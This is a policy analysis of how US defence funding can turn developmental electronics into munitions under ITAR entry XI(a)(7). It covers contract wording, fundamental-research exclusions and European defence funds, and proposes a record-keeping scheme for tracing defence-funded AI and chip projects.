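A licensing officer normally classifies a product by what it does or what it was designed for, but in the United States the source of funding can also matter. If the Department of Defense funded the development of an electronic system, the system may count as a munition under State Department rules, even though an identical one built with venture capital would be an ordinary dual-use item. One sentence in the contract can prevent this, so a procurement officer who has never handled an export licence may decide which department controls the technology.

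### The developmental entries

Category XI(a)(7) of *The United States Munitions List* (eCFR) covers "developmental electronic equipment or systems funded by the Department of Defense" through a contract "or other funding authorization". The list has similar entries for other goods. Each of these entries applies only to funding agreements from a certain date onwards.

| Developmental items | Entry | Agreements dated from |
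|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | VIII(f) | 16 April 2014 |
| Armour | XIII(e)(7) | 8 July 2014 |
| Secondary and hosted satellite payloads | XV(e)(18) | 13 May 2015 |
| Electronic equipment and systems | XI(a)(7) | 1 July 2015 |
| Chemical and biological countermeasures | XIV(n) | 28 July 2017 |
| Lasers, infrared imaging, guidance and related sensors | XII(b)(7), (c)(10), (d)(6), (e)(24) | 12 October 2017 |
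| Guns and ammunition | II(a)(5), III(a)(10) | 23 January 2021 |

An electronic system falls outside XI(a)(7) if any of these is true:

- It is in production.
- State has ruled, in a commodity jurisdiction determination, that it is subject to the dual-use rules.
- The Defense Department contract or other funding document identifies it as "being developed for both civil and military applications".

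BIS's *Specially Designed Decision Tool Glossary* counts everything before serial production as development, including prototypes and pilot production, and State's definition is much the same. So a trial batch of fifty circuit boards probably doesn't count as production. For satellite payloads, production makes no difference, because the entry covering them has only the other two exclusions.

An item that meets one of the exclusions is still a munition if another munitions entry describes it. Category XI separately lists custom chips programmed for defence articles and any equipment that a company is developing with classified information. Category XII lists multispectral cameras that automatically identify military targets, so such a camera is a munition even if the contract describes it as both civil and military.

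XI(a)(7), the electronics entry, also sets no minimum share of funding, so a small Army grant could make the entry cover a project that private investors mostly paid for. The entry for certain vaccines, by contrast, applies only if a Defense Department contract "exclusively funded" them. Money from NASA or the Department of Energy doesn't count under XI(a)(7). The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014) explains that a contract the Defense Department administers for another agency without contributing funds doesn't count either.

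### One contract, written two ways

Suppose a start-up in Pittsburgh wins an Army contract to develop a perception computer for ground robots. The computer uses the company's own AI accelerator to pick out obstacles in ordinary camera images. The company also hopes to sell the computer to makers of warehouse robots. The accelerator has a TPP of 3,200 and, like the Penang camera chip, belongs in the lightly controlled entry 3A991, because the company neither designs nor markets it for data centres.

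The engineering is the same in both versions of the contract, but in one the Army identifies the computer and its chip as being developed for civil and military robots, while in the other it mentions only its own robots.

With the wording, the start-up can usually send a prototype to a robot maker in Germany without a licence. Without it, the prototype is a munition, so the start-up needs State's permission to export it and must register with State as a manufacturer of defence articles even if it never exports anything. Finding a civilian customer doesn't change this, because State doesn't decide jurisdiction by how a buyer intends to use the item after export.

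The difference for staff can be larger. Suppose the company wants to hire an engineer who is now a Canadian citizen but used to be a Chinese one. BIS goes by her most recent citizenship, so it treats her as Canadian. State counts every citizenship she has ever held, so showing her the design is also an export to China, which State would normally refuse to license.

Then a Japanese fund offers to buy 8 percent of the company and wants a seat on the board. The parties to a deal like this must file in advance with the government's foreign investment committee if exporting the company's technology to the investor would require a licence. With the wording, no licence is needed for Japan and the fund can simply invest. Without the wording, the parties must file at least 30 days before closing. If a foreign buyer wanted control of the company, the start-up would also have to give State 60 days'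 notice before the sale.

Munitions control also hurts sales. If the German customer builds a munitions-controlled prototype into a test robot and ships the robot to Brazil, it needs American permission, even if the prototype is a tiny share of the robot's value. State's rules have nothing like BIS's usual 25 percent allowance for American content. A German buyer who knows this may well choose another supplier.

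All this ends when the box enters serial production and XI(a)(7) no longer covers it, unless another entry on the munitions list describes it. But the years before then are when a start-up is hiring, raising money and looking for its first customers.

It is less clear whether the chip alone would be a munition in the second version. The developmental entries for guns and aircraft also cover specially designed parts and components, while XI(a)(7) mentions only equipment and systems. The start-up could argue that a bare chip is a component and falls outside the entry, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument and ship one without asking State.

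### Records that matter years later

The start-up's paperwork can affect classification long after the contract ends. Suppose the company later designs a circuit board that fits both its warehouse computer and a military jammer. Category XI covers boards whose layout is "specially designed" for defence articles, so the company has to show that this board's layout isn't.

eCFR's *Specially designed* releases a part or piece of software if its developers knew it was for use with both munitions and unlisted products, or if they developed it for general purposes with no particular product in mind. The company must prove this with documents from the time of development, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. If it has none, it can't use either release, however many warehouses have since bought the board.

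The board might still qualify for the release that covers parts equivalent to those in an unlisted product already in production. This release favours a company that sells to warehouses before it sells to the jammer's maker.

These releases cover parts, components, accessories, attachments and software, but not complete systems. For some imaging systems, Category XII has its own test, based on whether the developer knew that both military and other users would buy the system. Here too, a company classifying its own product needs records from the time of development, but State can consider later evidence when it makes a formal ruling. A developer of infrared cameras with poor records therefore has a good reason to request a ruling.

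### What the contracting officer can choose

The simplest case is a product with real prospective civilian customers. The officer names the item in the contract, copies the regulation's phrase about civil and military applications, and keeps the supporting evidence on file. "May have commercial potential" is weaker wording because it could describe almost any product. If the product is purely military, the officer should leave the phrase out and warn the company, so that it can register with the State Department and budget for licences.

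Many projects combine dual-use and military technology. The Army might want the Pittsburgh computer plus an infrared attachment that recognises vehicles 4 kilometres away. The munitions list covers mobile infrared reconnaissance systems that recognise targets in real time beyond 3 kilometres, so no wording would exempt that combination. The officer could buy the common computer and the infrared attachment as separate items, each with its own description. The start-up could then keep selling the computer to warehouses, as long as the computer's design doesn't depend on the attachment.

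If the officer isn't sure, the company can request a commodity jurisdiction ruling and treat the item as a munition until the State Department answers. The department moved that procedure to section 120.12 of its regulations in 2022 (Federal Register, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, 2022), so a clause copied from an older contract may cite the wrong section.

The most common mistake is probably leaving civil use out of the contract, because an officer in a hurry describes only what the Army needs. While development continues, the two sides can amend the contract to record the technology's civil purpose, if there is one. It is unclear from the regulation whether such an amendment applies retrospectively, so the company would be safer with a ruling from State as well. In Lexaris's copy of the munitions rules, an item that State has ruled dual-use is not a defence article unless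 State later changes the list or rules again.

Companies can also put the required statement in the wrong document. XI(a)(7) requires it in the funding document, so a business plan that describes warehouse uses doesn't satisfy the entry, though it may help with the "specially designed" test. A subcontractor should ask for the statement in both its own contract and the main one, because the entry refers only to the "relevant" contract without specifying which one.

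Export status can also change later. If an Army engineer lends the start-up classified images to test the software, an ordinary computer may then be classed as a munition. None of these repairs licenses a prototype that is already in Germany, so the company would have to consider disclosing that violation to State.

Checking the wording takes little time. As an invented example, suppose a defence agency signs 500 electronics contracts a year and spends 15 minutes checking each, for a total of 125 hours. If 60 of them would otherwise have wrongly omitted the civil purpose, and each omission led to three State licence applications needing four hours of official work each, the check would save 720 hours of licensing work. It would save time overall unless such omissions were very rare. However, the procurement office would do the checking and the licensing offices would save the time, so someone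 senior to both may have to require it.

### Research that researchers may publish

University research often avoids these problems through the exclusion for fundamental research. The exclusion goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985 after a long argument about what the Soviet Union was learning from American universities. The directive covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control of such research, the directive requires the government to use classification.

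BIS and State have different exclusions for fundamental research. BIS excludes technology and software that come from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, and companies can qualify. State's exclusion applies only to accredited American universities and colleges. A university could therefore use State's exclusion for an Army-funded study of efficient neural networks, but a start-up couldn't use it for the same study. Both exclusions cover only information, so a prototype chip from the laboratory still needs a classification.

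A university loses State's exclusion if it or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results, or if the government funded the work and applied specific controls on access and dissemination. If a grant requires the Army's approval before any paper appears, a doctoral student from India who could have joined the project freely may need a licence to see its data. A professor can cause the same problem by promising in an email to hold back a paper. BIS does allow a sponsor to review a draft briefly for patentable inventions or its own confidential information.

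Contracting officers can accidentally remove the fundamental research exclusion. A standard Pentagon clause has long barred contractors from releasing unclassified information about their work without approval, unless the officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. If the officer forgets to make that determination, the restriction applies. The best time to fix this is before students join the project. BIS will treat results as fundamental research once the restrictions are lifted, but that doesn't excuse earlier disclosures to students.

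If only part of a project is sensitive, the officer can let the university publish its part and give the restricted work to a company. The university can still turn down risky partners without committing anyone to keeping results secret. Smith (2026), in *DOW Names 130 Foreign Institutions in Updated Tech Transfer Watch List*, describes a Pentagon list of institutions that American researchers should avoid working with because of the risk of unauthorised technology transfer.

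### Whether the funding test is worth having

The test protects technology that no control list yet describes, and it takes officials little work to apply. Officials needed several attempts to write thresholds for AI chips that were already on sale. For a secret Army project, they may not know what to measure until the prototype works. XI(a)(7) applies without such thresholds, and the control ends automatically when production begins.

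The government wrote these entries while it was shortening the munitions list. The State Department expected the full revision to remove 35,000 applications a year for permanent export licences, though Commerce would take on some of that work. A temporary control on new defence projects meant the government could drop broad categories with less fear of missing something that should be controlled.

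Companies objected at the time. One told State that the electronics entry contradicted the reform's promise of a bright line between the two lists, and three others warned that a system could end up on the munitions list solely because of its funding. State replied that this was "precisely the intent". The objection still has merit, since a chip is no more dangerous because the Army paid for it, and a commercial company that can raise money elsewhere may decide that Army funding isn't worth the trouble. But State's summary of the comments doesn't mention any company that had turned down a contract for this reason.

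In *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States*, Embree and Fein (2026) argue that Cold War controls on arms sales and technology transfer still hold back American and allied industry, and they want the government to update its munitions lists regularly. They are discussing defence exports in general. President Trump's executive order *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) aims to use arms sales to expand American production, but it didn't itself revise either set of regulations, according to JD Supra's *New Executive Order, 'Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy'*.

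Both sides may be overrating the test. It can't deter many well-advised companies if they can avoid it with one truthful sentence in the contract, and it offers little protection if an officer adds that sentence just to please a contractor. It mostly affects companies that didn't know to ask for the sentence. The Pentagon could require officers to choose between "civil and military" and "military only" in every development contract and give a line of evidence for the choice, so that an omission would no longer determine a technology's export status.

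### European defence funds

European governments generally classify a product by its technical features and whether it was designed for military use. Money from the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for joint defence research and development, therefore doesn't by itself make a product a munition. The fund instead controls the results through its grant conditions. Recipients own what they develop, but they have to notify the European Commission before transferring ownership to a country or company outside the EU and the few associated states, such as Norway. If the transfer would harm the EU's security interests, they may have to repay the grant.

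National governments still decide on export licences. If a French company developed a drone's vision system with EU money and wanted to sell the rights to a South Korean firm, it would deal with the Commission about the grant and with the French government about the export. Having to repay the grant is a modest deterrent if the buyer offers more than the grant was worth, so the national licence matters more for keeping the technology in Europe.

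The fund also requires that countries outside the programme can't control or restrict the results. This gives a European consortium a strong reason to avoid American parts covered by the State Department's rules, because the US government could then restrict where the finished product went. If the Army left the civil-and-military sentence out of the Pittsburgh contract, the start-up could lose that consortium as a customer too.

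## Tracking dual-use projects funded from defence budgets

Officials have to find a contract before they can check whether it mentions civil use. Defence money reaches AI developers through several channels, and no American budget document marks a project as dual-use.

### Where the money is

The Department of War, as the Defense Department has been called since September 2025, publishes the main public list of American defence research spending, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The administration requests $343.7 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation in fiscal 2027, compared with $143.3 billion in fiscal 2025. More than a third of the request is "mandatory" money, which Congress would have to approve separately from the annual defence appropriation, so the final total could be much lower.

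The budget sorts most of this money by how close the work is to a finished product.

| Stage | Fiscal 2025, $ billion | Fiscal 2027 request, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Applied research | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Advanced technology development | 9.8 | 17.4 |
| Component development and prototypes | 35.7 | 103.8 |
| System development and demonstration | 23.9 | 48.3 |
| Management support | 12.7 | 13.6 |
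| Upgrades to systems in use | 51.4 | 132.8 |
| Software pilot programmes | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The Golden Dome missile defence fund makes up the remaining $17.5 billion of the request. A university study of efficient neural networks would belong in the first or second row. The Pittsburgh start-up's robot computer would probably come under advanced technology development or prototypes. Questions about export status usually start in those two categories.

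Several organisations spend defence funds on AI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research, and the Defense Innovation Unit adapts commercial products for military use. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the Pentagon's central AI office.

| Budget lines, $ million | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
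| DARPA, all research | 4,409 | 4,789 | 5,039 |
| Defense Innovation Unit, two main lines | 711 | 2,633 | 956 |
| CDAO, main development line | 330 | 14 | 11 |
| Alpha-1, another AI programme | 49 | 646 | 1,470 |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | – | 226 | 54,600 |
| Small-business research, defence-wide agencies | 568 | – | – |

About $2.2 billion of the Defense Innovation Unit's 2026 funding came from a one-off law that Congress passed in July 2025. The Autonomous Warfare Group's request is more than half of the prototype category, but $53.6 billion of the request is mandatory funding. The small-business row is empty after 2025 because agencies normally fund these awards from their other research budget lines during the year, so the amounts appear only afterwards.

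Much of the money goes out through "other transaction" agreements. Officials negotiate the terms with a company instead of using the standard federal procurement rules, which many commercial firms find too burdensome. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that the Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through agreements for prototypes and production in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Secretary made these agreements the default for software programmes.

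### Why no line shows a total for dual use

Congress controls defence research spending by budget line. The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement for the 2026 defence appropriation defines a "program, project, and activity" using the R-1 and similar documents. A manager therefore must know which line a project belongs to, but gains nothing by recording that the project also has civilian uses.

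Searching budget line names for AI doesn't work either. In fiscal 2026 the Army had three lines named after artificial intelligence and machine learning, totalling $68 million. For 2027 it requests nothing for any of them. The Army is unlikely to have given up on AI, so the work has probably moved into lines named after vehicles, missiles or networks. DARPA's lines for electronics and for information technology ended in 2025. Its largest applied research line is now called "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics", for which it requests $1.6 billion.

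Adding up the channels would count some money twice. Other transaction agreements are a way of paying companies, so a DARPA project that uses one can appear in both DARPA's budget and GAO's total. GAO also left research agreements out of its review, although they are meant to encourage dual-use research, according to the Pentagon's guide. The 2027 request includes $58.7 billion for classified programmes, and the R-1 gives almost no detail about them.

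Only the company and the officials who fund a defence project know whether it also has civilian uses. Outsiders can't work this out through better calculations, so the company and the officials would have to record it when they sign the funding agreement.

### European and NATO money

The European Defence Fund began with €7.95 billion for 2021 to 2027, a third of it for research and the rest for development. Its regulation reserves 4 to 8 percent for disruptive technologies but sets no share for AI or for dual-use work.

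Horizon Europe, the EU's much larger research programme, originally required its projects to focus exclusively on civil applications. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception for start-ups backed by the European Innovation Council's accelerator, and that July it proposed opening the programme's successor, due to start in 2028, to dual-use research. NATO's own accelerator, DIANA, gives selected start-ups €100,000 and can add up to €300,000 in a second phase.

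These grants are small compared with American awards, but they complicate record-keeping. A company in Tallinn could use NATO money to test a navigation chip, EU money to develop it and national money to put it in a drone. Each funder would have its own file on the company, and the Estonian licensing officer might not have any of them.

### Four agreements with AI developers

In June 2025 the CDAO awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth $200 million each, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The office said the purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a multi-step task (Intelligence Community News, *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*). Anthropic describes its award as a two-year other transaction agreement for prototypes.

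These awards are difficult to trace to an appropriation because the R-1 doesn't name recipients and the Pentagon can spread payments over several years and lines. The four ceilings total $800 million, nearly two and a half times the CDAO's main development line for that year. The next year, the CDAO's line fell from $330 million to $14 million. Much of the work had probably moved to the Alpha-1 line, which grew by about $600 million in the same year, but anyone tracking only the CDAO's line might have concluded that the Pentagon had almost stopped developing AI.

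A company may also receive far less than the ceiling. Microsoft's agreement to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets, adapted from a commercial product, was worth up to $21.9 billion. After technical problems and delays, the Army reduced the programme, and by April 2025 it had committed about $1.4 billion, or 6 percent of the original ceiling. The Anthropic agreement may also fall short of its ceiling, given the company's dispute with the government in 2026 over military uses of its models.

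Tracing defence funding forward to a commercial product is no easier, because the products existed before the awards. Anthropic planned to draw on Claude for Enterprise, which businesses already used, and on models it had built for government. Kelly (2025), announcing Google's award, says that the Pentagon may deploy Google's existing AI technology. Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* that, on the day of its award, xAI said it had joined the General Services Administration's purchasing schedule, from which other federal agencies can buy.

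An improvement made for the Pentagon could therefore reach civilian customers in an ordinary software update. The public documents don't show whether this has happened. A better way to fill in forms wouldn't matter much, but if the company has taught the model to plan the movements of a drone swarm, the update could put a military skill on sale worldwide.

### Checks while a project runs

At milestone reviews, senior officials decide whether a large weapon programme can move from technology development to system development and then to production. These reviews, and the tests that inform them, can stop a failing project. The Army paused testing of a long-range howitzer in December 2022 after finding that the new turret and gun tube couldn't withstand repeated firing, and it cancelled the project the next year.

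Milestone reviews mainly cover cost, schedule and whether the technology works. They are a natural time to ask who else might buy the technology, but many AI projects never have one. The Pentagon's faster route for prototypes allows five years and typically requires fewer reviews. A $2 million software award may require only a final report and a demonstration.

Since 2022, federal law has also required agencies to examine the cybersecurity, patents, foreign ownership and employees' foreign ties of companies that apply for small-business research awards. The companies must disclose links to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and report changes during the award. These rules identify existing investors, but they are less useful against one who arrives a year after the award ends, when the company is looking for money to start production and no longer has to report changes.

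Under research-security rules set out in a presidential memorandum of January 2021, university researchers who want federal grants must disclose foreign positions and funding, and institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must run a security programme. Officials can use the disclosures to identify researchers with undeclared foreign posts, but not to track what happens to the algorithms those researchers develop.

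### What the auditors found

GAO's audit found errors in how the Pentagon tracks its own agreements. For its report to Congress on fiscal 2023, the department manually collected data on prototypes that had led to standard production contracts. GAO examined the 48 contracts listed in that category and found that only seven belonged there, while most of the rest were other transaction agreements. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of that year's data request, which may have caused some of the mistakes.

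The department also has trouble identifying who does the work. About half of the money for prototypes goes through consortia, which are groups of companies and universities that a management organisation runs for the government. One such organisation, Advanced Technology International, appears in the records as the recipient of $15.5 billion over four years, though it passed most of it on. In 2022 the government added fields to its procurement database for the organisations that do the work. GAO checked 2,431 consortium records from fiscal 2023 and 2024 and found that 395, or 16 percent, still named the management organisation.

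The database is part of the cause. If officials set up a consortium as one agreement and add each project as a modification, the software copies the original entry into every modification, and they can't enter the new company's name. They usually have the name in their own files.

According to the database, 94 percent of the $62.9 billion went to agreements with significant participation by "nontraditional" contractors, companies that don't usually work for the Pentagon. But an agreement qualifies if one such company supplies a key component, so the figure doesn't show how much these companies received. Congress gave the Pentagon until December 2025 to set up a process for tracking their awards.

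GAO also examined what 18 weapon programmes did or planned to do after the prototype stage. Ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts without using the special authority for follow-on awards, two planned to use that authority, two would stay with prototype agreements and four hadn't decided. GAO chose the 18 from Army missile and artillery programmes and military satellites, so the proportions may not hold for AI software. A project is hard to track when it moves to production because its contract number changes and the Pentagon has no systematic way to link the old number to the new one. Its developmental munitions status may also end at that point.

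Commercial sales are even harder to track. Under a standard research contract, a small company or university that patents an invention must state in the patent that the government supported it, so an official can search for the statement years later. But the parties to an "other transaction" agreement can negotiate different patent terms, and software companies may not patent their work at all. Once the agreement ends, officials usually hear about the product again only if the company applies for a licence, asks for a classification or comes under investigation.

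### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

The Pentagon once had a document meant to give export officials this knowledge, the Militarily Critical Technologies List. Congress called for the list in the Export Administration Act of 1979, and it became a technical reference that described which technologies mattered to military power and at what level of performance.

GAO (2006) found that parts of it were so old that the Air Force had told its staff not to use it. A companion list of emerging technologies was also out of date, and some parts of the department didn't know it existed. Several parts of the department had started tracking foreign technology on their own, including the Army, which had set up international centres to follow research abroad.

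The Pentagon tried to repair the list. According to GAO's *Defense Technologies*, it consulted users, and officials decided that the list's purpose was to support export control decisions. In October 2008 it issued an instruction defining that purpose. It also added a search engine and updated every section at least once. In 2011 it cut the programme's funding, which had been $4 million a year. GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) found that the list was out of date again and no longer being updated. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Assessment of the Department of Defense Militarily Critical Technologies Program* (2016) found that even the 2008 instruction no longer described current practice.

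The department later began a different list, covering acquisition programmes, manufacturing capabilities and research areas as well as technologies. GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies*, published in 2021, found that officials hadn't decided how to communicate the list inside the department or to other agencies. Officials at State, Commerce and the Treasury told GAO that they could use it if they received it in a usable form.

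Four million dollars a year is small for a department of this size, but money was only part of the trouble. Experts wrote the list in addition to their ordinary work, and its readers often didn't trust it. In AI, a section could be obsolete before the experts had agreed on it. The 2027 budget request includes $10.9 million for "Critical Technology Analysis", but the R-1 doesn't show whether any of that would pay for the newer list.

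### The Defense Technology Security Administration

The Pentagon's export reviewers work in the Defense Technology Security Administration. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this agency leads the Pentagon's technical and security review of the licence applications that the State Department refers, analyses the risk of releasing technology and helps shape export policy. It also reviews the dual-use applications that BIS refers.

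Its money comes from the defence budget's operating accounts, not from research funds or from Commerce. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit O-1* (2026) shows $43.8 million in fiscal 2025, $38.3 million in 2026 and a request for $47.1 million in 2027. Funding fell 13 percent in 2026, while the research budget grew 47 percent. The 2027 request is about 14 cents for every $1,000 the Pentagon wants to spend on research.

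The budget exhibit doesn't give a headcount. At the $308,000 per post that BIS used in its 2027 request, $47.1 million would pay for about 150 people, but some of the money must go to computers and contractors. The number of licence reviewers is probably well below 150, and they cover missiles and aircraft as well as chips.

In November 2025 the Department of War (2025) ordered the agency moved from the under secretary for policy to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. DSCA's *Department of War Finalizes Realignment of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency* (2026) announced on 10 February that the move was complete. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DOW Restructures Foreign Military Sales, Prioritizes Speed, Efficiency* lists faster weapons sales to allies as one aim. Staff who look for risks in transfers now report to an official whose job includes completing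 more of them. A reviewer who recommends denial may find it harder to get a senior signature within the five days the appeal process allows.

The move could still help with tracking. The acquisition office oversees the contracting system, and the November memo describes a plan to combine its data with records on technology protection and arms sales. A reviewer who could see that the Army had paid for a chip would know which engineer to call.

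At present, whether BIS learns of a defence-funded advance in time to control it depends largely on luck. Suppose an Army laboratory learns that a new chip design lets a cheap drone recognise vehicles without a radio link. The laboratory's engineers know which performance figure matters, and BIS needs that figure to write a control list entry. BIS might get it through the search for emerging technologies, from a Defense official who happens to know the project, or from a licence application. But the company developing the chip will apply only once it has a foreign buyer. By then BIS may not have time to write an entry and may have to send the company a letter instead.

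### Seven fields for each project

An official could trace most projects with seven pieces of information, nearly all of which somebody already has.

| Field | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| A project number that stays the same under later contracts | Officer making the first award |
| Budget line | Same officer |
| Company doing the work, and its ultimate parent | Company or consortium manager |
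| What the item does, with its main performance figure | Project engineer |
| "Civil and military" or "military only" | Contract |
| Export classification, and who decided it | Company |
| Latest event: new owner, production, first commercial sale or cancellation | Company |

The Pittsburgh start-up's entry would describe a perception computer developed for civil and military robots. It would list the chip's TPP of 3,200 and the company's self-classification of the chip under 3A991. If BIS later considered narrowing the exemption for chips outside data centres, an official could search for funded chips with a TPP above 2,400, find this one and ask the Army what the change would bring under control.

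The burden depends on how many projects the system covers. Suppose the Pentagon starts with AI, chips and computing, makes 3,000 awards a year in these fields, and spends 20 minutes filling in each record and 5 minutes updating it in each of the next three years. Once the system has run for a few years, this work would take 1,750 hours a year. If the Defense Technology Security Administration spends three minutes on each new record and two hours on each of the most interesting 5%, it would need another 450 hours. The total of 2,200 hours is about one and a half full-time posts, or roughly $450,000 at BIS's cost per post.

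The estimated cost is about eleven times the $40,000 the Pentagon spent preparing the R-1, and less than 1 percent of what it requests for the Defense Technology Security Administration. The estimate excludes software and the companies' own time. If each record took an hour instead of 20 minutes, the work would nearly double to 4,200 hours but still need fewer than three people.

Companies might object that they chose other transaction agreements to avoid paperwork. Their duty to report events could therefore end three years after the last payment, though they would still have to report a sale of the company to a foreign buyer. The government would lose track of some older products, but that would be a reasonable trade-off for keeping commercial firms willing to take part.

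A more serious objection is that a searchable list of promising military projects would attract spies. Officials could keep the performance figures in USXPORTS, the classified system that Defense's licence reviewers already use, and put only the project number and company name in the ordinary procurement database. BIS staff who write control lists would then need access to the classified figures, which some may not have.

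The records would also omit technology that the Pentagon doesn't fund. Nvidia designed the H100 for commercial customers, so BIS would not have learned about it from a file of defence projects. Officials would still need technical advisers and contacts in industry to follow such products.

The form will fail in the same way as the 2023 data request if nobody checks the entries. An auditor could compare 59 random records a year with the original agreements. If 5 percent of all records were wrong, the sample would probably include at least one error. The Pentagon could add the form's fields to the process Congress already requires for tracking awards to nontraditional contractors, so that its officers fill in one form instead of two.
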